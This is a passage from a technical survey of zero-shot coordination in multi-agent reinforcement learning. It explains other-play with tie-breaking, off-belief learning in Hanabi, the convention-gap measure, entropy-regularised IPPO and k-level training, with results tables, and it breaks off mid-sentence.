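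Even with the right symmetries, other-play may leave agents with no way to choose between equivalent options. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must privately pick the same card out of five. Other-play prevents habits such as "always pick green" without replacing them, so two agents with no other information match only one time in five. The paper's method shows each agent where its partner's network is directing its attention, so the pair can settle on a card during the game. This raised cross-play scores, but it gives the agents a channel between them that ordinary other-play does not provide.

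### Two best policies that fail together

The proof that other-play is the best shared method assumes that other-play has only one best policy, apart from relabelled versions. Treutlein and colleagues disproved this assumption in 2021 with a game of two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they pull different levers. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled. Treutlein and colleagues use a broader version of other-play that can swap the players as well as the levers.

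Nothing distinguishes the two levers at first, so both players choose at random and match half the time. If they match, the lever they both pulled is now distinguishable from the other. They can then match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Neither rule depends on the levers' labels, so both rules still work however the levers are relabelled.

If the players miss each other in the first round, they match in the second only if one of them repeats and the other switches. Their positions are mirror images, so no symmetric rule can tell them which player should switch. The best they can do is choose at random again, which earns 0 on average. Either rule therefore has an other-play value of

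$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1+0) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and no other policy does better. But if one player follows "repeat" and the other follows "switch", a match in the first round guarantees a miss in the second. Their average score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1+0) = -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Treutlein and colleagues also observed this problem in practice. Of the 320 policies they trained with other-play, 51% learned one rule and 49% learned the other. When they paired policies from ten separate runs, the average score was −0.03, close to the 0 expected from an even split.

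With ten levers instead of two, the ambiguity disappears. After a match, the players can still repeat their choice, but "switch" no longer specifies a single lever because nine others remain. Repeating is therefore the only best rule, and Treutlein and colleagues consider it sensible. Whether other-play has one best policy or several can thus depend on small details of a game.

They suggest that the same problem may explain part of the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play scores for SAD with other-play in Hanabi. The rule about the fifth card fits this explanation because it works well between copies of the same agent and stays the same under every colour permutation. Their experiments do not test Hanabi, though, and imperfect training could also account for some of the gap.

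Other-play leaves room for too many conventions in the two-lever game, but adding more symmetries to fix this can remove useful conventions in other games. Treutlein and colleagues compare other-play with a general method for choosing between equilibria that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988. Applied to the ten-lever game in its standard form, that method allows separate relabellings for each round. The players can then no longer coordinate on "the lever we both pulled last time" and have to choose at random in both rounds.

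### Breaking ties, and why that is not enough

Treutlein and colleagues make the dispute precise by defining the label-free coordination problem. Each designer receives the same game with its labels shuffled, trains a pair of players on it and keeps one of them. The players kept by different designers then play the original game together. The task is to find the training method that gives the highest average score if every designer uses it. A method that sometimes learns "repeat" and sometimes "switch" satisfies the definition of other-play but does not solve this problem.

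Other-play with tie-breaking repairs other-play by adding a shared rule for ranking the best policies. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, gives each a number and keeps the one with the highest number. A policy's number is the average output of a randomly initialised neural network over the records of many games played with that policy. All the designers use the same network.

The ranking must not depend on labels either, so the software renumbers the actions in each record before passing it to the network. The first action to appear becomes 0, the next new action becomes 1, and so on. A game in which both players pull the left lever twice then has the same record as one in which both pull the right lever twice. A game in which they switch still has a different record, so the network can rank "repeat" and "switch" differently.

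In the two-lever game, the average score between separate runs rose from −0.03 without tie-breaking to 0.14 when each designer chose from two policies, 0.48 with four, and 0.50 with eight or more. Two policies often follow the same rule, which leaves the designer no real choice, but all eight follow the same rule less than 1% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the method solves the label-free problem in any game, with a score equal to the highest other-play value.

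Hu and colleagues' claim that other-play is the best shared method for designers without common labels therefore holds only if all its best policies are compatible, as they are in the lever game with a single 0.9 lever. Otherwise designers also need a way to break ties, and an agent's score in other-play training may overstate how well it will do with agents from other runs.

Treutlein and colleagues are not satisfied with their own solution. The tie-breaking network is itself an arbitrary convention, which the designers share by using the same random seed, and zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid such agreements. Only 4 of the 20 networks they tried ranked "repeat" above "switch", although they consider "repeat" the more reasonable rule. A tie-breaker based on a natural preference, such as a preference for simpler rules, would be easier to defend. Where practical, a central authority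 could instead recommend an arbitrary tie-breaker.

Other-play has a deeper problem in a second game, which resembles the two-lever game but gives one player an extra task in a third round. The players are no longer interchangeable, so after a miss in the first round they can follow a rule that always makes the same player switch. Such a rule guarantees a match in the second round, so all the best policies under other-play include one. The choice of which player switches is still arbitrary, though, and separate runs made different choices. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random after a miss, as in the first game. That policy scores lower, so other-play does not learn it and no tie-breaker can select it. Any method that did learn it would fail to solve the label-free problem.

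Treutlein and colleagues conclude that hiding the labels is the wrong way to formalise zero-shot coordination. In the setting they propose instead, designers may agree on the general ideas behind a training method but not on random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes a separate implementation. This setting excludes a shared tie-breaking network, but Treutlein and colleagues admit that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they offer no formal definition.

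Wolski and colleagues tested one part of this proposal in 2026 using Yokai, another cooperative game. They trained other-play agents with 22 implementations that differed in such things as the type of network, the initial weights and the way the learning rate changed during training. They discarded the 11 implementations whose agents averaged less than 5 points in self-play. Among the rest, agents from separate runs of the same implementation averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. Code changes of this size did not make other-play agents less compatible. But one team produced all the versions by adjusting a single algorithm, so the versions varied less than programs that separate teams might write from a general description.

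## How does off-belief learning stop agents from reading hidden meanings into actions?

Off-belief learning trains agents to treat every past move as if it came from a fixed base policy, and to expect every future move to come from the policy they are learning. If the base policy moves at random, an agent learns nothing from a partner's choice of hint beyond the hint's literal content, so a private code can't start. Unlike other-play, which blocks only codes that depend on labels the designer knows how to shuffle, off-belief learning needs no list of symmetries and also blocks rules such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card".

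### One policy for the past and another for the future

In self-play, Alice's signals and Bob's interpretations develop together. Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, prevents this by fixing before training how Bob interprets moves.

Call the base policy $\pi_0$ and the policy in training $\pi_1$. Let $\tau$ be the full history of a game, including the hidden cards, and $\tau^i$ the part that player $i$ has seen. Many full histories usually fit what the player has seen. The belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)$ gives the probability of each one on the assumption that everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far. The value of the player's position is then

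$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau),$$

where $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the average score still to come if everyone follows $\pi_1$ from that point on. The value of a single action, $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)$, uses the same belief but has the player take action $a$ before continuing with $\pi_1$. The new policy gives more probability to actions with higher values, according to the softmax rule:

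$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)/T\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a' \mid \tau^i)/T\right)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the policy favours the best action. If there are two actions, worth 5 points and 1 point, a temperature of 1 gives the better action a probability of about 98%. Lower temperatures bring it closer to 100%.

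Because Bob's future moves come from $\pi_1$, Alice can expect him to use any facts she gives him well, so she learns to give him useful ones. But she gains nothing by using a code, because he will interpret her move as if $\pi_0$ had made it.

### Why there is only one answer

Hu and colleagues prove that each combination of base policy and temperature gives exactly one $\pi_1$. The proof assumes that players take turns and that the game has a maximum length, and it works backwards from the last turn. Nothing follows that turn, so the value of each action depends only on the rewards and the player's belief about the past. That belief depends only on the rules and $\pi_0$. The softmax rule converts these values into a single set of probabilities, and actions of equal value get equal probability, so ties don't need to be broken at random. Once the policy for every possible last turn is known,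 the same calculation gives the policy for the turn before it, and so on back to the first move.

The same calculation cannot start in self-play because Bob's belief on the last turn depends on how Alice signals, and the best way for her to signal depends on how he will respond. Several codes can make his belief correct and her signaling the best choice given his response.

If two designers choose the same base policy and temperature and calculate exactly, their agents are identical and score as well in cross-play as in self-play. A second theorem limits how much worse than the base policy the new one can be:

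$$J(\pi_1) \geq J(\pi_0) - \frac{t_{\max}\,T}{e},$$

where $J$ is the average score when everyone follows the policy, $t_{\max}$ is the maximum number of turns and $e$ is about 2.718. The subtracted term appears because the softmax rule sometimes picks an action that isn't the best. In an 80-turn game with a temperature of 0.01, it is about 0.3 points.

The new policy $\pi_1$ may not be an equilibrium, since a player who knew that their partner followed it might do better with a different policy. But designers can apply the method repeatedly, using each new policy as the next base policy. If the policy eventually stops changing, no player can gain more than $t_{\max}T/e$ by switching to another policy while the others keep following it.

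The uniqueness proof fails for games in which players move at the same time. If two players each pull a lever once, simultaneously, they have no past moves to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players move in turn, with the first move hidden from the second player, but the order chosen can change the resulting policy.

This makes the answer unique but not necessarily good. In the game with nine levers worth 1.0 and one worth 0.9, suppose the base policy is random. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each of the nine levers worth 1.0 looks slightly better than the tenth. At a low temperature, the second player picks one of the nine at random. The first player expects this and does the same, so they match one time in nine and average about 0.11, whereas other-play earns 0.9. Off-belief learning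 is better suited to preventing arbitrary signalling conventions than to finding a good convention for choosing between options.

### What a random partner's move reveals

A random base policy limits players to grounded information because its moves have no connection with the hidden cards. By Bayes' rule, a player's belief in a history $\tau$ is proportional to

$$P(\tau)\,\prod_t P(o_t^i \mid \tau)\;\pi_0(a_t \mid \tau_t^{-i}),$$

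where $o_t^i$ is what player $i$ observes on turn $t$ and $\tau_t^{-i}$ is what the partner had seen by then. If $\pi_0$ makes each move with a fixed probability, the last factor is the same for every history that fits the observations, so it cancels. The observations still count, and they include which cards a hint pointed to. Hu and colleagues prove that $\pi_1$ then approaches an optimal grounded policy as the temperature approaches zero, meaning the best possible play for a team that draws no inferences from its members' choices.

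In the earlier Hanabi example, Alice names green, and Bob's green card has a two-in-nine chance of being playable. Bob interprets the hint as if it came from a random partner, who would be just as likely to name green if the card were a green 5. He therefore keeps his estimate at two in nine, even if the real Alice names green only when the card is playable.

Hanabi's rules make this slightly inexact. A hint must match at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the partner's hand, and a random choice among them reveals a little about that hand. Fukushima and colleagues simulated partners that chose randomly among legal hints. Cards failed only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted. This leak follows from the rules and is the same in every training run, so it does not lead separate runs to develop different codes.

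### The cat-and-dog game, move by move

In the original cat-and-dog game, the team loses 5 points for removing the barrier, gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. It gets 1 point if Alice bails out and 0.5 if Bob does. With a random base policy, Bob assumes the light has nothing to do with the animal.

| Alice's move | Bob's best reply | Team's total |
|---|---|---:|
| Set the light on or off | Bail out, because a guess averages 0 points | 0.5 |
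| Remove the barrier | Name the animal he sees | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Bail out | None, because the game is over | 1 |

Alice should therefore remove the barrier. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, and their off-belief agents did this, earning 5 points in both self-play and cross-play. The self-play agents all learned light codes, so they earned 10 points in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest, where the codes were opposite.

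The researchers also tried cognitive hierarchies, an older approach in which agents at each level learn the best response to partners at lower levels. At level 1, Alice expects Bob to move at random in the future as well. If he picks each of his three options equally often, setting the light earns about 0.17 points on average and removing the barrier loses about 4.83, so she bails out for 1 point. At higher levels, these agents adopted an arbitrary light code without ever learning to remove the barrier. Off-belief learning avoids this problem because it assumes that only past moves were random.

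Hu and colleagues also built higher levels of off-belief agents, using each level as the base policy for the next. In theory the policies at these levels are also unique, but in practice separate runs began to differ. The researchers attribute this to rare situations, where higher levels amplify small training errors. Suppose a level-1 Alice almost always removes the barrier but, through training noise, switches the light on for 0.2% of cats and 0.1% of dogs. A level-2 Bob who sees the light on believes there is a two-in-three chance that the animal is a cat. Guessing "cat" now earns him 3.3 points on average, more than bailing out, so he guesses "cat", and a level-2 Alice with a cat can earn 10 points by switching the light on. If another run had the opposite noise, its agents would learn the opposite code. Hu and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature or stronger regularisation, which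 discourages extreme policies, could prevent this.

### Imagined hands for large games

Hanabi has far too many possible histories for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues let the new policy play whole games and use a second network, the belief model, to replace the actual history with an imagined one. They don't play randomly up to some turn and train the new policy from there, because random play rarely reaches the positions that matter to good players.

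The belief model learns from games played by the base policy. It takes what a player has seen and predicts that player's hidden hand, one card at a time from oldest to newest. The software knows the true hand and trains the model to give it a high probability. The learning agent then trains on what Hu and colleagues call fictitious transitions:

1. The agent picks an action in the real game, based on what it has seen.
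2. The belief model draws a hand that the agent might hold if the base policy had made all the earlier moves. The software creates a copy of the game with this hand.
3. The agent takes its action in the copy, and its partner replies there using the current version of the new policy.
4. The training target for the action is the reward from both moves plus the estimated value of the agent's next turn in the copy:

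$$G'_t = r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_a Q(a \mid \tau'_{t+2}).$$

The real game then continues from its own state, which supplies the next position for training.

Suppose Alice has begun to name green only when Bob's green card is playable. In ordinary self-play, Bob would try the card, score a point and become more likely to play after such hints. In off-belief learning, the belief model samples a green card that isn't playable in about seven cases out of nine. Playing it in those cases loses a life, so Bob learns not to play after the hint, even though the real card would have scored.

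Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary self-play agents would still develop conventions if they were given grounded beliefs as an extra input, and that the input would lose its meaning. To prevent this, the imagined hand has to determine the rewards used in training.

### Higher levels bring conventions back

The level-1 agents scored 20.92 in two-player Hanabi self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of about another 28%, but those cards were safe whatever their colour. Late in a game, with lives to spare, the agents sometimes gambled on a card they knew nothing about.

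A grounded policy cannot draw every reasonable inference from a sensible partner's move. For example, a sensible partner who passes up an apparently good move probably has a reason. Level 2 can draw this inference because it takes level 1 as its base policy. Level 3 then builds on level 2, and so on. The table shows averages over five runs per method and includes an other-play agent with the same network design and an added card-prediction task.

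| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---:|---:|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 |

The difference between levels 1 and 4 suggests that inferences from a partner's choices add about three points to these agents' scores. Most of that gain comes at level 2, and agents at every level lose less than half a point in cross-play. Level 4's lead over other-play was larger with three players, where it averaged 23.02 in cross-play and other-play averaged 17.36. Hu and colleagues also tested the two-player agents with outside partners, including a bot trained on human games.

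The new conventions come from grounded play. To get its partner to play a card, a level-1 agent may have to name both the colour and the rank. It starts with whichever hint gives the partner the better chance of having a playable card. The order of the hints therefore reveals something about the card, and the next belief model learns this from level-1 games. The level-2 agent acts on that information, and later levels strengthen the pattern. Separate runs can develop the same conventions because they all start from the same random policy.

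### How far plays go beyond the literal hints

Scores do not show which inferences an agent makes. Fukushima and colleagues measure them through the convention gap, which compares how often cards should fail on literal information with how often they do fail:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of plays, $\hat{p}_i$ is the literal probability that play $i$ fails, and $y_i$ is 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The next playable cards in those colours are the red 2 and the blue 4. If eight unseen cards fit the hints, including one red 2 and two blue 4s, the literal probability of failure is 5/8. If players succeed with such cards more than 3/8 of the time, the gap is positive.

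The researchers prove that the gap averages zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices depend on hidden cards only through what those choices literally reveal, and the player uses only the visible record of the game. In a simulation that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points over 2.06 million plays. They then applied the measure to pairs of people and to the published off-belief agents in self-play, including a level 5 agent that Hu and colleagues released but did not report on.

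| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier, yet lose fewer lives than level-1 agents, as expected from Hu and colleagues' account of the levels. Level-1 agents tend to hint at useful cards, so the cards they hint at are safer than those a random partner would hint at, whether or not the receiver notices. The small gap at level 1 therefore does not mean that the agents learned a private code.

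The average also obscures errors in the opposite direction. Level 1 rarely played its newest card when no hint had pointed to it (2% of its plays), but when it did, the card failed about 14 percentage points more often than predicted. A plausible reason is that the partner would probably have hinted at a good card, so the lack of a hint was a bad sign that the agent had learned to ignore.

Most of the rise in the gap comes from the convention in the green-card example, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), cards that level 5 played immediately after a colour hint had a 41.1% literal chance of failure but failed only 0.8% of the time. These plays produced about three quarters of level 5's total gap. Level 5's agents did not need to train together to learn the convention. The five level-5 runs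 largely agreed in common situations and differed mainly in rare ones.

People had almost the same gap as level 5 after colour hints, but they also used a convention that no level learned to use much. In this convention, which the H-Group teaches as a "finesse", a player hints about one card to get their partner to play a different one. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which people played a card that no hint had pointed to, right after a colour hint about another card. Going by the hints' literal meaning, 69.6% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did. The researchers suggest that a hierarchy built on a fixed base policy may be unable to express this kind of hint. The games came from a website whose community teaches conventions, so casual players might have a smaller gap. A larger gap also doesn't mean better play, since level 5 averaged 24.16 points and the people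 averaged 18.52.

Agents from different levels can still misread each other. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 1 with level 5, the team averaged 19.33 points, compared with 21.09 for level 1 in self-play. The level 5 agent kept treating colour hints as a sign that a card was safe to play, and 13.3% of the cards it played right after such hints failed. Levels 2 to 5 worked well together, and each pairing averaged between about 22.8 and 23.8 points. Designers who want compatible agents should therefore agree on a level as well as a method, or at least avoid mixing level 1 with the rest.

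### Blocking one convention, then several

Fukushima and Puphal also tested what happens when an agent cannot use a convention. Whenever a level-5 agent was about to play a card in a chosen situation, they blocked the play and made the agent take its next-best action. They used the same 1,000 decks throughout and did not retrain the agents. Because blocking any frequent play disrupts a game, they also blocked plays at random at matching rates.

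Blocking all immediate plays after colour hints lowered the average score from 24.10 to 22.07. But agents made many of those plays a turn later, with the same low failure rate. Banning agents from ever playing a card known only by its colour lowered the score by 5.77 points and shrank the gap to 3.5 percentage points.

They then divided the plays into narrower situations and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking only the largest contributor lowered the score by 0.39 points, while random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27. The difference of 0.12 was too small to distinguish from zero. The losses from blocking each of the eight situations separately added up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84 points and reduced the gap from 21.3 to 14.3 percentage points.

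The combined loss in performance is larger because the agents can use the same information in other ways when only one convention is blocked. So a convention may account for many plays and still be easy to replace. The experiment probably overstates the lasting losses, though, because agents that could retrain might find more substitutes. It also suggests that banning a trained agent's conventions one at a time would work less well than preventing them during training.

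### Errors in the belief model

The uniqueness theorem assumes exact beliefs, but large games rely on a network that learns them from examples. At level 1, the network learns from games of random play, which score close to zero, and then has to generate possible hands in games that reach about 20 points. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) showed how much this mismatch can matter in a harder version of Hanabi, with two lives instead of three and the check that rejects impossible hands turned off. The belief model produced a valid hand on only about 83% of turns during level-1 training.

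Their repair, off-team belief learning, takes half of the belief model's training examples from positions in the next level's games. The real game follows the next level's moves, so the model trains on the kinds of positions where it will be used later. Each training example comes from an imagined copy of the game in which the base policy makes the latest move, so the model still learns what that policy's moves imply. The share of valid hands rose above 99.5%, and the level-1 cross-play score rose from 16.71 to 21.15. With the check left on, the score rose less, from 20.17 to 21.05.

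The policy can also fail in unfamiliar positions. In ordinary three-life Hanabi, cross-play with plain off-belief learning peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 at level 5. Cui and colleagues therefore trained each policy in games with partners from neighbouring levels as well. This is safe because off-belief learning replaces the past, so the partner's real habits cannot become a code. The added training, together with a belief model trained on the same wider range of games, raised level-5 cross-play to 24.30. Cui and colleagues describe their methods as heuristic approximations that do not converge to the exact solution.

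Forkel and colleagues reached the same cross-play score of 24.30 without the repair, by building off-belief learning on IPPO and training to level 6. Success in Hanabi may not carry over to other games. In Yokai, the cooperative game that Wolski and colleagues used to test other-play, Chirra and colleagues list level-4 off-belief learning at 4.5 in self-play and 2.8 in cross-play, while other-play reached 4.8 in cross-play. Proving that an exact calculation has one answer evidently does not guarantee that separate training runs will find it. Wolski and colleagues also leave open whether off-belief agents stay compatible when different teams write the code.

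### A simulator, many levels and no adjustment to partners

Off-belief learning needs a simulator that can start the game from an imagined state. This is easy for a card game whose software can deal any hand, but Chirra and colleagues list the requirement among the assumptions that limit the method's use. Developers who can only observe agents in a real setting cannot change the hidden facts and replay the next two moves.

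Each level also needs its own policy and belief model. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, one run up to level 6 took more than 240 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with just over 40 for ordinary IPPO. Because their computing power was limited, they trained off-belief agents only for two and three players and used only IPPO for four and five.

Off-belief learning also limits how well agents adapt to a new partner. Suppose the partner names green five times, and each time the card turns out to be playable. A person would probably start to read the hint as a sign that the card is playable. A level-1 agent has learned to read each hint as a random choice, so the pattern gives it no reason to change. Higher-level agents recognise the conventions of the level below, but they are not trained to pick up different ones during a game. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often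 adapt to each other and introduce conventions as they play, and that building agents that do the same would take fundamentally new methods. They add that people discard in predictable ways, which off-belief learning does not reproduce either.

Extra training with a new partner may not solve this. In the experiments in *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023), off-belief agents adapted to unfamiliar Hanabi partners less well than independent Q-learners, which learn the value of each move through ordinary self-play.

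## Which other training methods make separate training runs compatible?

Other methods reduce private conventions in two main ways. Some add randomness during training, so that a chance preference fades before it becomes a shared convention. Others train an agent with a range of partners, so that it cannot rely on one partner's habits. The simplest of these methods, ordinary self-play with one setting raised, achieves the best cross-play score in two-player Hanabi.

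### A reward for unpredictable moves

The setting is the entropy coefficient in IPPO, the self-play learner that Forkel and colleagues tested. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

Entropy is zero if the agent always picks the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Training rewards the agent for its score plus $\alpha$ times the entropy, so a larger $\alpha$ keeps its actions more random.

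Forkel and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. The rows show one player's choice, the columns show the other's, and both receive the same payoff:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

In self-play, a pair can earn 2 points if both agents choose the first action or both choose the second. Swapping those two actions leaves the game unchanged, so about half the runs will learn each. Pairings of agents from different runs then earn 2 points half the time and −2 the other half, averaging 0. If every run learned the third action, every pairing would earn 1.

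Suppose chance leads both players to choose the first action 2 percentage points more often than the second. The first action is then worth 0.08 points more than the second. Training can settle only where each action's probability follows

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(Q(a)/\alpha\right),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's value against the partner's current policy. This is the softmax rule from off-belief learning, with $\alpha$ as the temperature. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the rule turns a lead of 2 points into one of about 3.6, so the preference feeds on itself. At $\alpha = 1.2$, the lead shrinks to about 1.9 points and eventually disappears. The calculation puts the switch at about 1.1, and in Forkel and colleagues' experiments it fell between 1.0 and 1.2.

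At $\alpha = 1.2$, the players choose the first two actions about 28% of the time each and the third about 44% of the time. They average only 0.69 points because their choices are still too random. Greedification fixes this by making the agent always take its most likely action after training. Here that is the third action, so every pairing earns 1 point. The softmax rule ranks actions by value, so even when the agent's preference is weak, its most likely action is the best one against the partner it trained with.

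### One resting point for every run

Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of the kind they study has a finite entropy threshold above which training converges to the same policy from any starting point. That policy respects every symmetry of the game, even though nobody tells the learner what the symmetries are.

The proof starts with training on the bonus alone, which has a single resting point, the uniformly random policy. Adding a small amount of reward moves that point slightly without creating another nearby. A separate bound shows that a strong bonus pulls extreme preferences back, so training cannot settle far away. Relabelling a resting point under a symmetry always gives a resting point, and since only one exists, the relabelling must leave it unchanged.

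This result also applies to codes that are not based on labels. Other-play does not eliminate a rule such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card", but above the threshold two runs cannot learn different rules of that kind.

The theorem assumes that the policy is a table with separate entries for every situation, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered noisy updates of ordinary size. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding a mistake in the proof, though they still believe the result is true. Hanabi agents use neural networks and noisy updates, so the evidence for the method in Hanabi is experimental.

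The form of the bonus matters too. In a common alternative, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an agent is also rewarded for reaching situations where it can act more randomly later. Suppose a score of 2 in the three-action game opens an extra round where both players choose among ten actions that do nothing. Under maximum-entropy learning, a larger bonus makes that round more attractive, which encourages the players to settle on the first or second action. IPPO's bonus doesn't have this effect because the entropy of later situations isn't counted in an action's value.

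### Near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi

Forkel and colleagues compared many entropy settings in two-player Hanabi, then trained new agents at the best one, 0.05, so that a lucky set of runs would not inflate the result. The new agents averaged 24.45 in cross-play, compared with 24.30 for the best off-belief agents. The table shows cross-play scores for two network designs, both with memory. The second design processes information visible to all players separately from information visible to only one.

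| Players | Low setting (0.01) | High setting, first design | High setting, second design |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.46 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.59 |

The high setting was 0.05 for up to four players and 0.08 for five. It barely lowered scores in two-player self-play. With five players and the first design, cross-play scores were still about 2 points below self-play scores, which suggests the setting was slightly too low.

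Agents trained at different settings also played well together if the settings were high and fairly close, so designers would not have to agree on an exact number. The researchers found a similar pattern in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver meals. In some kitchens, cross-play kept improving up to a setting of 0.50, whereas earlier studies had used at most 0.1. Some of the incompatibility attributed to self-play may therefore come from choosing settings only for their self-play scores.

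The Hanabi test had only four or five runs per row, so it could miss a rare run that learns something different. Still, the gap between the low and high settings is far larger than the variation between runs.

### Where high entropy leads to poor play

Some good policies depend on a partner who almost never makes a mistake, and high-entropy training cannot produce such a partner. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the cat-and-dog game, removing the barrier loses 3 points, and either player can bail out for 1 point. Agents learned to remove the barrier at entropy settings of 8.1 to 8.5. Under the softmax rule at 8.1, when Bob sees the animal, he names it correctly about 71% of the time, bails out 23% of the time and answers wrongly 6% of the time. His reply is worth about 6.7 points on average, so removing the barrier still earns 3.7 points, more than the 1 point from bailing out.

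If the penalty for removing the barrier is 8 points instead, Alice still gains 2 points overall by removing it when Bob is reliable. But with the Bob just described, she would lose about 1.3 points, so she bails out. Lowering the entropy setting would make Bob more reliable, but it would also let the light-bulb codes return. Forkel and colleagues found no setting that produced the best symmetric policy in this version.

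They also describe a game in which two players earn 3 points if both choose the first action, 3 if both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing if their choices differ. With a nearly random partner, each of the first two actions is worth about 1 point and the third only about 0.67. The trained policy therefore favours the first two equally, and the players average 1.5 after greedification, although they would earn 2 if both always chose the third. By the same reasoning, high-entropy agents would pass over the 0.9 lever in the lever game and match one time in nine, as off-belief agents do.

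In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only at settings so high that the agents could barely learn.

### Mistakes by the training partner

Another way to add randomness is to change the partner's moves. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) first measured how often a new partner would make the same move as an agent's training partner. Across 900 pairings of Hanabi agents, this similarity correlated strongly with the cross-play score (0.87 to 0.91).

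The researchers then trained agents by self-play for 400 rounds, followed by 100 rounds in which the software replaced 20% of the partner's moves with random ones. Average cross-play rose from 13.55 to 15.72 for independent Q-learners and from 7.70 to 11.38 for a related method that divides the team's expected score between the players. For SAD, the rise from 14.12 to 14.70 was smaller than the standard error of either average. These gains may be modest partly because the agents had already learned a code before the random moves began. An agent trained with occasional random moves may keep its code but rely on it less.

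### Why k-level training failed at first

In k-level reasoning, a form of cognitive hierarchy, each level learns the best response only to the level directly below, starting from random play. In principle, the random policy determines every level above it, so separate runs should agree. In 2020, Hu and colleagues tried this in Hanabi, finishing each level before starting the next, but without success.

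*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to training with a frozen partner, whose quirks the agent learned. A level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. Teams with unfamiliar partners lost all three lives in about 20% of games, compared with 0.4% for training pairs. In more than 90% of these losses, the network had assigned a positive value to the play that lost the last life, which suggests that the agent was in a position unlike any it had learned from.

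The researchers' main change was to train all the levels at once and regularly send each level the latest copy of the one below. Each agent's partner was now nearly random at first and kept changing, so the agent saw more situations, and its partner's moves carried less information that a private code could use. Level-5 agents then averaged 23.16 with level-4 agents from other runs, and their cross-play score with one another rose from 17.17 to 22.14.

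Adding one more agent, trained alongside the others to play well with every level, raised cross-play to 23.29. The method needs neither known symmetries nor a simulator that can rewrite the past. But it starts from much weaker agents than off-belief learning does. Its level-1 agents are trained as if future moves were random as well as past ones, and they average about 4 points, compared with almost 21 for level-1 off-belief agents.

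### Training with a pool of partners

An agent can also learn from a pool of fixed partners. In fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, designers run self-play several times and save copies of each agent at different stages of training. They then train a new agent to score well with the whole pool, in which the earlier copies stand in for less skilled partners. In a cooking game, agents trained this way scored higher than self-play agents did when paired with people or with new artificial partners.

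Separate runs may still produce pools that leave out important strategies. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, therefore reward the pool for variety. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as

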